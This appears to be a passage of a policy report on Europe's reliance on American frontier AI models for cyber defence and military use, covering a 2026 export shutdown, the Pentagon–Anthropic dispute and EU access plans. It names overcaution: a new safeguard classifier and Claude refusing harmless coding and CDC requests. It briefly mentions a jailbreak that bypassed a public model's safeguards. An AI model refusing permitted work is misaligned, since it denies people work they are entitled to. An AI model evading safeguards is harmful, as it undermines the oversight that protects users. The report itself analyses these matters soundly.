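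A licence, in the ordinary sense, is permission that you need before you act, with a penalty for acting without it. That describes the situation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June, when Lutnick's letter required export licences for them. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. Commerce had not sent OpenAI a letter, as far as anyone has reported, and the company could legally have launched as planned. But OpenAI received the request two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, and Altman plainly did not welcome it. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description of the summer of 2026. Whether it still fits depends on how the government uses a framework that outsiders cannot read. No later refusal has become public, and the arrangement did not stop OpenAI from supplying ENISA quickly in September.

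A clear procedure matters more to European customers than whether the system is labeled as licensing. Under an openly acknowledged licensing law, a bank or cyber agency could read the criteria, see whether its country qualified, and know when to expect an answer. The 2025 framework would have treated Portugal worse than Spain, but Portuguese officials could at least have looked up their country's tier and lobbied for a better one. An informal understanding between a company and the White House gives foreigners nothing to apply for or appeal against, which makes the voluntary system worse for allies in this respect than many forms of licensing.

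Anthropic does not oppose government control in principle. Shortly before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Some people suspected favouritism in June. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a California judge struck down one version of the designation in August as a violation of the company's constitutional rights, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. No evidence shows that the dispute caused the export order, but a European ministry choosing between American suppliers now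 has some reason to consider each company's relations with the White House.

### Security and the Chinese alternative

There is a serious security case for being able to stop a model quickly. Chinese state-backed hackers had already used an Anthropic product for espionage in 2025. If someone found a way to access Mythos 5's full abilities through Fable 5, any customer could become a capable attacker. A rule that took six months to write would come too late, while an is-informed letter takes effect the same afternoon. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding and debugging requests.

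The case for this order is much weaker. Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on other models and found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is correct, Chinese and Russian intelligence could still get from a Chinese supplier whatever the order denied them. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

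The order's treatment of Mythos 5 is even odder. The jailbreak was a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around, and Anthropic controlled the risk by choosing its users. The jailbreak was a reason to fix or withdraw Fable 5, but not an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders.

Critics also say that such orders drive customers to China. An industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers will find it harder to commit to American AI if they think Washington can disable it. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, contrasts the order with the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad. The administration accepted similar reasoning about hardware in 2025, when it loosened controls on Nvidia's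 chips for fear that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the Anthropic order "baffling" given that policy.

Open weights give Chinese developers an obvious selling point, because a customer who has downloaded them can keep running them whatever Beijing or Washington decides. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does. Reiners finds the timing unfortunate, since the EU had only recently accepted Washington's view of the security risks in Chinese technology.

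So far this is mostly a forecast. The shutdown reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology, but there is little evidence that European governments or banks have replaced American models with Chinese ones because of it. Defenders have a particular reason to hesitate, because switching would set them back about five months in capability and lose them most of the value of early access. They are more likely to keep the American model for daily work and a Chinese one in reserve. American companies would lose few sales at first, but each further shutdown would give their customers a reason to use the Chinese model.

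## Dependence in cyber defence and the armed forces

The June shutdown showed how quickly a European user can lose an American model. It showed less about how much harm the loss would do, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only three days old. The harm depends on what the user was doing with the model and what else could do the job. Dependence means relying on a supplier that the user could not replace, at tolerable cost and in the time available, if supply stopped. A ministry whose press office drafts letters with Claude uses a foreign product but does not depend on it, because the staff could switch to another chatbot.

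### Three tests of dependence

Telling dependence from ordinary use requires knowing how fast supply can stop, how long a replacement would take, and what would fail in the meantime.

How quickly a model can be cut off depends mostly on where it runs. In June, Anthropic needed only hours to switch off models in data centres it controlled. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work stopped in the middle of tasks. Companies' continuity plans covered suppliers that fail, but not a healthy supplier obeying an order. Financial trouble could also interrupt supply. American AI companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, and some might close if investors lost confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski think a buyer would more probably take over a failing company, though its prices and pace of research might then change.

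Users cannot stockpile a hosted model the way Germany stores gas for the winter or armies store shells. If they lose access, they keep only the answers they have already received. Downloaded weights, by contrast, do not run out.

A programmer may need only an afternoon to connect a tool to a different model, but getting permission to use that model on secret data takes far longer. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before military staff may use it. The replacement may also be worse, since European users would have to fall back on Chinese or European models if Washington restricted every American developer at once.

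The disruption in the meantime ranges from none to extensive, depending on how the model is used. A town council that loses its translation tool translates more slowly, but a network operator that relies on a model for overnight monitoring may not respond to an intruder until morning.

A user has to answer all three questions together. A service that can stop within an hour creates little dependence if a substitute is ready the same day, but a service that takes two years to replace is a problem even if the supplier gives a year's notice.

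### Chokepoints and panopticons

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of how states exploit such reliance. Many economic networks have a few hubs through which almost everyone's business passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

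Their examples include the payment network Swift. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained Swift's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 Swift disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI follows the same pattern, with a handful of products and the clouds that serve them as the hub. They describe the June directive as closing a chokepoint, which is right about the mechanism, but the comparison with Swift has limits. A bank cannot leave Swift on its own, because a payment network is useful only if other banks are on it too, whereas an agency can switch from Claude to another model without anyone else switching. Washington would therefore have to restrict several AI companies to cut off access effectively. The directive showed that Washington could cut allies off, but it did not coerce them,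 because it came with no demand on any European government.

The panopticon effect fits a hosted model better. A messaging service can carry encrypted text that it cannot read, but a model normally has to process its input in readable form to answer. A European agency that scanned its systems with a hosted model could reveal to the provider:

- the code of systems that exist in only one country
- each flaw the model finds, often with an exploit that proves it works
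- how long the agency takes to repair a flaw, if it checks the patch with the same model
- what worries the agency, since a sudden run of questions about one brand of firewall suggests a break-in
- any passwords, network maps and staff names in the files

In 2025, Anthropic exposed a Chinese espionage campaign that had used its model. From its records, the company worked out which steps the operators had given to the model and roughly how many organisations they had targeted. This was a good use of monitoring, but a provider could learn just as much about a defender from records of the defender's work.

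The records of a vulnerability scan would give an intelligence service a list of targets and instructions for attacking them. The service could get these records by hacking the provider. American authorities could also get them legally under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets them compel American providers to hand over data under the providers' control, even if it is stored abroad. Keeping the data in Frankfurt does not remove that risk if an American company can read it.

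No public evidence shows that an American agency has obtained a European defender's scans in this way. Providers have strong commercial reasons to protect customers' secrets. Some customers are also exempt from Anthropic's usual data retention, which leaves less to seize later, though the provider's machines still process their code. The risk is lower for a public open-source program, where a scan reveals little apart from the new flaws, than for a defence ministry's personnel system, where it reveals a great deal.

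### What a cyber agency would lose, task by task

Much of the work done by agencies such as the BSI and ANSSI does not need a frontier model. The European Commission says in its action plan that AI already available, including open-source models, can strengthen the EU's cyber resilience. The table assumes that an agency loses its best American model overnight and has no replacement ready.

| Task | Model it needs | Effect of the loss |
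|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs and security alerts | A competent older or open-weight model | Delays begin at once and end when staff connect another model |
| Reviewing ordinary code and patching known flaws | A competent older or open-weight model | Some work waits for a few days |
| Responding to a break-in | A reliable model that staff already know | Serious if it happens during an incident |
| Proving that a suspected flaw is exploitable | A strong model with few restrictions | Unconfirmed flaws pile up |
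| Searching for zero-day flaws in national systems | The best model available | The agency finds fewer flaws, or finds them later |
| Judging what a new frontier model can do | That model | No substitute |

AI most plainly saves defenders time in sorting alerts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite companies that monitor other firms' networks and say AI has cut the time an investigation takes from hours to minutes. They also cite an IBM survey in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved more than $2 million per breach on average. The survey dates from 2024, well before Mythos, so those savings cannot have required a frontier model of 2026. AI may not account for all of them, since an organisation that buys good security tools probably does other things well.

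An agency can therefore change suppliers for this work without losing much quality, but if it has reorganised around a model, it cannot go long without one. Alerts arrive all night, and if the agency has moved its junior analysts to other jobs because the model reads the logs, it has nobody to put back on the night shift. It may then need a replacement model more urgently for this task than for any other, even though this task has the least need of a frontier model. Having a second model already connected and tested would remove most of the danger.

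By contrast, an agency can probably pause its search for zero-days for two weeks without harm, but a weaker model may miss flaws. Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than Claude Opus 4.6 had. Mozilla's better methods explain part of the increase, but a defender who went back to the older model would still expect to miss many flaws.

The length of the loss determines whether this amounts to dependence. Open-weight models have been matching restricted American ones after about five months. An agency that lost Mythos 5 in June could have been running a similarly capable model on its own machines by November. Until then it would have searched with a weaker model, as would attackers without frontier access. An attacker who already had a frontier model, such as a foreign intelligence service, would have gained the most from the interruption.

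Testing a new model's abilities is the clearest case of dependence, because nothing can replace the model under test. If AISI or ENISA loses access, it has to rely on what the developer and the US government choose to publish. A government's warnings to others then become less well informed, although no network is directly harmed.

In mid-2026, European cyber agencies generally used American frontier models but did not yet depend on them for most of their daily work. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly call the exposure prospective, but their reason is that most successful intrusions still rely on basic failings. They expect the exposure to grow as models improve. The Commission's proposed guidance on access is meant to set out what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model.

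### What the armed forces and NATO run

Much military AI makes little use of frontier models. The software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle is small and runs on the drone, so nobody can withdraw it by closing an account. European companies are strong in this field. In 2023, for example, Germany chose the Munich company Helsing, together with Sweden's Saab, to supply AI for electronic warfare on its Eurofighter jets.

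Large language models and the platforms around them search reports, combine intelligence from many sources and help staff plan. The table lists some of the main agreements that NATO and European defence ministries announced between spring 2025 and January 2026.

| User | Supplier and system | Hosting, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| French defence ministry | Mistral (French): language models, software and services | French infrastructure |
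| NATO's Allied Command Operations | Palantir (American): Maven Smart System NATO | Not specified |
| JATEC, a NATO–Ukraine centre in Poland | Google (American): cloud with AI tools | Cut off from the internet |
| German armed forces | Google (American): cloud | Cut off from the internet, in the forces' own data centres |
| British Ministry of Defence | Google (American): cloud | Cut off from the internet, in the United Kingdom |

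France has gone furthest towards relying on a domestic supplier. Its framework agreement, managed by the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, lets the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission use products from Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own models. This arrangement carries little risk of a sudden loss of access, because American officials cannot close an account that a French ministry holds with a French company, and models on French servers would keep running if the transatlantic cables were cut.

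France's armed forces ministry is less independent in hardware. A consortium of the French company Orange and America's Hewlett Packard Enterprise won the contract for its classified AI supercomputer. The American government could block the sale of the next machine, but could not easily stop the one already installed. The ministry would feel the effect over years, as the machine aged and parts wore out, and would have time to find an alternative.

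NATO's communications agency bought Maven in March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. The system combines intelligence and battlefield data so that officers can plan and choose targets faster. NATO mentioned large language models in its announcement but did not name any, so outsiders cannot tell which AI company could interrupt the system. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements to the contract, and NATO called it one of the quickest in its history. Replacing Maven would probably take longer, since staff would have to move their data and learn a new system.

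American experience suggests that such a platform becomes harder to remove the more it is used. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the US version has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. Once a force has retired its old systems, it has nothing to go back to. There is no public evidence that NATO has replaced its older systems to that extent.

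The Google clouds leave the customer more dependent than the French arrangement does, but less dependent than a hosted service would. They have no internet connection, so Google cannot switch them off from California the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But the customer still needs Google for security updates, repairs and new models. An American order to stop that support would leave the system running but ageing, so a defence ministry might have months rather than hours to react.

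Some European intelligence services have decided to stop using an American platform. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, announced in June 2026 that it was dropping Palantir for ChapsVision, a French company. Germany's Office for the Protection of the Constitution has made a similar change, according to the German Marshall Fund. The DGSI first bought Palantir's software in 2016, so replacing it took about a decade. The agency had no deadline, however. If it had lost Palantir overnight, it would have replaced the software much faster, but with months of disruption.

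### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, while Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Politico report that President Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States decides which allies get the most advanced AI.

America's own agencies were well ahead of Europe's. Stanciuc reports that the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, had been testing Mythos for defence and digital espionage, and that in one government test the model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. European armed forces have classified systems of their own and often buy American equipment, so their systems probably contain similar vulnerabilities. An ally with access to the model could look for them, either to help fix them or to spy.

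Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that NATO had to adapt to a threat that AI was fundamentally changing. She argued that if allies moved first, they could have every capability available to their adversaries. In early July, most European members needed American cooperation to do this with Mythos 5.

Stanciuc expected the official agenda barely to mention any of this. Ambassadors had approved a short declaration beforehand. According to RUSI's *NATO 3.0 to Emerge at Ankara Summit Amid Fragile Unity*, it reaffirmed the commitment to collective defence, called Russia a long-term threat and promised €70 billion in military aid to Ukraine for 2026. It also said that European allies and Canada were taking on more responsibility for the alliance's defence. This is hard to reconcile with an arrangement in which one member controls the others' access to the best tools for finding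 flaws in military software. On the summit's first day, the Commission published its action plan in Strasbourg, warning that AI for cyber defence must not create new strategic dependencies. The plan did not bind NATO, although the EU and NATO share most of their members.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military has more bargaining power over American AI companies than any European ministry. It still lost a supplier in 2026, because of both the supplier's rules and the US government's anger.

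American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

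In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the first threat treats a company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

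Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, and he made the designation formal on 3 March.

#### How the interruption worked

Civilian agencies lost access to Claude within days. The government's procurement agency suspended it on a shared platform the same evening, the personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", advice that would have been more useful before the supplier had gone.

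The Pentagon was able to keep Claude running while it looked for replacements because Anthropic had supplied copies of the model to the Pentagon or its contractors. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy after deployment, and cannot see the military's prompts. It therefore has no technical means to enforce the usage limits in its contract.

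The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's models was set to take about seven months, despite an enormous budget and three other American suppliers. In early March its chief information officer gave units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended around the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the classified work was due to be off Claude by October. Google's Gemini was already on the Pentagon's AI portal, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Claude kept working during this period, so the change was orderly, and the Pentagon might have moved faster in an emergency where Claude had stopped working.

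#### The rulings so far

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and misapplied the law. In a four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government backed away from that claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides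 were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court in Washington, considering a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, reached a different result. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what the law counts as a supply chain risk.

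At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI is. One called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability and a loss of trust are sufficient grounds, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI company after a quarrel, because every large language model is unpredictable in the same way. When Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, it similarly argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) has the petition's main arguments). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent reported on 21 October.

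The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out under the 2018 law.

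#### What a European ministry can take from it

The government's initial concern was reasonable, because a general should not have to consult a software company's terms of service in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement could have failed when the Pentagon most needed it to work. The California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but objected to the government also punishing Anthropic.

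If a European force uses Claude through Anthropic's cloud, the company could cut off its access in wartime, as it can switch that service off and did so in June. Michael feared that Anthropic could do the same to the Pentagon, but it could not disable the Pentagon's own copies. Hosted customers also face restrictions on use, which take the form of refused prompts. In 2025 America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A European laboratory that studies nerve agents could expect similar refusals and would have less influence over how soon they were fixed.

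European forces should also look closely at the limits developers set on the use of their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. That limit did not protect people in Europe, and the same terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

Washington's retaliation could have reached Europe through contractors. Read literally, Hegseth's post of 27 February covered any European arms maker that sells to the US military, and would have made such companies choose between the Pentagon and Claude. It would also have made American suppliers of NATO drop Anthropic from all their products. The government said only later, to the California court, that the designation was much narrower. According to a note from the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, contractors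 could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### Whether the dependence is mutual

European officials sometimes answer that America needs Europe too. AI companies need foreign customers to pay for their data centres. The makers of the most advanced AI chips need lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most precise kind. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan and South Korea also hold important parts of the supply chain, and argues that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without these countries.

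All of this is true, but the three tests give very different results for the two sides.

| | Hosted American model | Dutch lithography machines |
|---|---|---|
| How fast supply can stop | Hours | A ban on new sales can start at once, but installed machines keep working while ASML services them |
| How long replacement takes | Days for a weaker model, months for an equal one | Many years |
| What fails in the meantime | Scans, alert handling and other current work | Mainly plans for new chip factories |

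Europe has more leverage in the long run, but America's takes effect faster, which matters more in a crisis that lasts 18 days. A Dutch ban on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines would first hurt chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, and only later the American AI companies that use their chips. It would also make chips scarcer for Europe. ASML develops the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the company. No European government could credibly threaten so much damage over a suspended chatbot, and none is known to have tried.

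Mutual dependence did not deter the June shutdown. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving all foreigners worldwide, so it was willing to sacrifice the foreign revenue that was supposed to restrain it. Deterrence works only if decision-makers consider the consequences before they act. The department skipped interagency review and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, so it probably did not spend long considering US dependence on ASML.

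Commercial pressure may have helped to end the shutdown sooner. The administration wanted to sell American AI abroad, and American companies and security experts protested. But Anthropic was also adding the new safeguard that officials wanted. American organisations got Mythos 5 back well before European ones, which suggests that European leverage was not decisive.

The need for foreign customers restrains Washington more over years than over weeks, because customers who fear a cut-off look for alternatives. Emmanuel Macron warned publicly in 2026 that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its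 own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016, and until then European users had to trust Washington to leave GPS on.

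## Bargaining for access

Europeans relied on GPS until Galileo was ready, and their cyber defenders will probably rely on American models until something else is as good. In the meantime, Europe can try to make its access more dependable. Developers could publish their criteria for admitting users, contracts could require service to continue during a dispute, and the US government could promise not to cut allies off. Europe could also look for leverage, something it can offer or withhold.

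These remedies address different risks. Published criteria would have helped ENISA in the spring, when outsiders could not tell what Anthropic wanted from applicants, but not on 12 June, when Anthropic cut off organisations it had already accepted. A contract can limit a supplier's own choices. Anthropic reserves sole discretion to withdraw cyber access, so a large customer could ask for written reasons, a notice period and the right to keep using an older model during a dispute. But no contract can oblige an American company to disobey an export order. Only the US government can remove that risk, and its promise is worth little unless it will still have reasons to keep it in a crisis.

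### The Commission's blueprint

The EU began with criteria. In its action plan of 7 July, the European Commission said it would write a "European Blueprint for structured access" together with ENISA. Structured access means releasing a model in stages, or to chosen users under conditions, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. The blueprint is to be a guidance document that tells developers how they can give European organisations their strongest cyber models. According to the plan, it should contain:

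- criteria for different kinds of user, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers, and a way to identify them
- security conditions, so that a new user doesn't become an easy route to the model for an attacker
- a mechanism for getting access to eligible organisations quickly, which should also encourage developers to announce planned programmes early and users to share what they learn
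- contingency measures, in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model

Makers of widely used software and equipment are missing from the list of users, although giving them early access protects the most people. The list only gives examples, so the Commission can and should add them.

Early notice could be the most useful part, because it would help to avoid another wait like ENISA's for Mythos 5. If a developer told the EU about a new programme two months ahead, an agency could prepare an isolated machine and clear the contract with its lawyers before the model came out. Common security conditions could save more time, since a second agency could reuse the checks the first had passed. But developers would have to accept the EU's conditions as sufficient, and so would American officials for the highest tier of Anthropic's programme.

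The plan gives little detail about the contingency measures, except that they will define what the EU does when access stops. Useful measures would record which agencies use which model for which task, name a tested substitute for each, and specify who calls the US government. That would shorten the disruption to routine work, but not to the search for flaws that are hard to find.

The blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers", so developers need not change their practices. The Commission offers them a modest incentive to follow it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already gives staged access as an example of a safety measure. The blueprint would describe further measures of this kind, which developers could cite when the AI Office asks how they control the risk of misuse.

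The Commission can hardly object to a developer restricting a dangerous model when that passage of its own code suggests doing so. The action plan accepts that restrictions may be justified on safety grounds and objects mainly to the secrecy about who gets access.

### Joint purchases, test networks and evaluators

The Commission will also "explore" with member states whether they could buy access to frontier models together. A joint contract would help small countries most. A Maltese ministry has few lawyers to spare for negotiating a clause on liability for stolen passwords, and an American company has little reason to rewrite that clause for Malta alone, though it might do so for 27 governments.

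Developers vet users before granting access to their least restricted models, and lack of money was not what kept ENISA waiting in 2026. A larger order would not make an agency's network more secure. With a joint purchase, one suspended contract could also stop work in many countries on the same day, so the buyers would need at least two suppliers. Some national agencies might prefer to stay out because national security is their governments' own responsibility and a shared contract could reveal what they use.

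According to the European Commission's short summary of its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the testing platform from ENISA and the Joint Research Centre is meant for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, finance and public administration. A grid operator, for example, could watch a model scan and repair a simulated control room before using it on a real one. To save time, the organisers will mostly adapt existing simulated networks. Companies can lend theirs and may receive combined results in return. ENISA is to decide who may use the platform and to pool the findings.

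Participants bring their own access keys, so the platform won't provide access to any model. It could still improve their bargaining position. If an operator sees an open-weight model do 90% of a job in a realistic test, both the operator and its American supplier know how much the operator would lose by leaving.

The planned EU evaluation capacity would measure what new models can do and whether their safeguards work, which is roughly what Britain's AISI does. Developers could use it for the independent outside tests that the code of practice expects, and it would warn governments of new risks. It would not certify models. The Commission plans to launch a call for it in 2027.

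A pilot campaign for critical open-source software could also spread the benefits of frontier models without giving many people access. Governments, companies and EU bodies would sponsor particular projects by lending their maintainers skilled staff or AI models and tools. The plan cites the security company Black Duck, which found open-source components in 98% of the codebases it examined. One sponsor with a good model could therefore protect many users, provided they install the patches.

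The Commission gave itself until the end of 2026 to deliver the blueprint, the testing platform, the open-source pilot and a "Grand Challenge" to build AI that helps repair flaws. By early December there was no public sign that any of these was ready. The blueprint could easily appear in the last week before Christmas, but that would be more than two months after Anthropic published its own criteria. It could still be useful for the tier that Anthropic reviews with the US government, where applicants know least about how they will be judged, and for the contingency measures, which no company will write for Europe.

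### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

Since 2 August, the EU has also had binding powers over general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for serious, wide-reaching harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission can ask a developer for information about such a model and for access to evaluate it, and can require the developer to reduce a risk. Ultimately, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

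A regulator's access is for checking the model and the developer's precautions. Officials could have the model attack a test network to measure its abilities. They could not let the Portuguese tax office use it to scan the office's own code, because that has nothing to do with whether the developer complies with the act. A developer would have good grounds to challenge an access request whose real purpose was to supply a national cyber agency. The action plan also states that testing a model for defensive use needs different skills and resources from evaluating its risks, and that the testing platform is not for checking compliance with the act.

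Evaluation would still help defenders indirectly. If the AI Office had tested Mythos 5 in August, ENISA could have given governments better warnings, subject to the act's confidentiality rules. But if the Commission used its harshest sanction and ordered a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, European defenders would lose the model while attackers elsewhere might not. That makes the threat less believable as a way to get ENISA access than as a response to a model that is too dangerous to sell.

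#### A model that is not for sale in Europe

The hardest legal question concerns models that a developer never places on the EU market. Under the act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. The answer differs across the models and events of 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. If they did not supply those models to anyone in the EU, the Commission has no clear right to evaluate them, even though the weaknesses concern algorithms that protect European traffic. The act's preamble excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product it supplies to others or affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that breaking encryption affects the rights of everyone who relies on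 it, but that would be a bold reading, and a court might take years to decide.

Anthropic gave a short list of organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. If any of them was in the EU, Anthropic had arguably supplied the model there, even if access came through free credits. Otherwise, the model was probably outside the Commission's reach. A company that wants to avoid European scrutiny of its most dangerous model therefore has a reason to leave EU organisations off the list, even though the EU wants them included.

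The Commission has a better argument for access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same model with more restrictions, and Anthropic sells it in Europe. The act regulates models, and the Commission is supposed to check the safeguards around them, so it could ask to test the model with those safeguards off. Anthropic might reply that the two are separate products. There is no public ruling on the point, and the Commission is not known to have made such a request.

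### Whether the EU should press harder

The action plan could be called timid. It creates no duties, includes only a promise to "explore" joint purchases, and leaves the evaluation capacity until 2027. CEPS argued in June that Europe had about six months to act, and by that standard the plan is late. It also puts much of the testing outside the AI Office, although CEPS wanted the office to do its own.

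A bolder plan might oblige any developer that sells models in the EU to publish its criteria for restricted versions, treat European applicants like American ones, and give notice, where the law allows, before withdrawing access. This would require a new law rather than Commission guidance, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Guidance that arrives in six months has some advantage over a slower law when each new model gives defenders a lead of about five months.

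The opposite worry is that legal pressure would make developers release their models later in Europe, or not at all. Meta has done both with its products. It launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the United States and Britain, and in 2024 it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Those cases mainly involved other EU laws, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way, and a five-month delay would eliminate a European defender's head start.

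So far there is little sign that developers are delaying frontier models in Europe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission's powers took effect, and ENISA had access to it within about a week. The act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so any delay would be the developer's choice. One model is weak evidence, though, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers, as far as is publicly known. Developers may behave differently once it does.

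The risk of delay depends on what the EU demands. Anthropic has already published most of its criteria voluntarily, so requiring developers to publish theirs would add little burden and seems worthwhile. Requiring them to give European agencies an unrestricted model would be much more burdensome and would probably backfire, because developers could avoid it by not selling that model in Europe.

### Britain's exchange of expertise for access

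Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot fine anyone. Yet AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November. Developers give it early access because it offers them a credible test and a list of weaknesses. Few companies could easily build a test network like Zero Energy and then persuade outsiders that their own results were fair. The tests also give British ministers early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

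Neither side needs a court to enforce this exchange, and they can repeat it with each model. But giving AISI models to test does not help a hospital repair its systems. Expertise gives a developer a reason to offer access, but it doesn't bind the US government, whose June order covered British users along with all other foreigners. Some of Britain's advantages, such as the NSA's briefing on cryptography, may also come from decades of shared intelligence, which a testing laboratory in Brussels could not quickly match.

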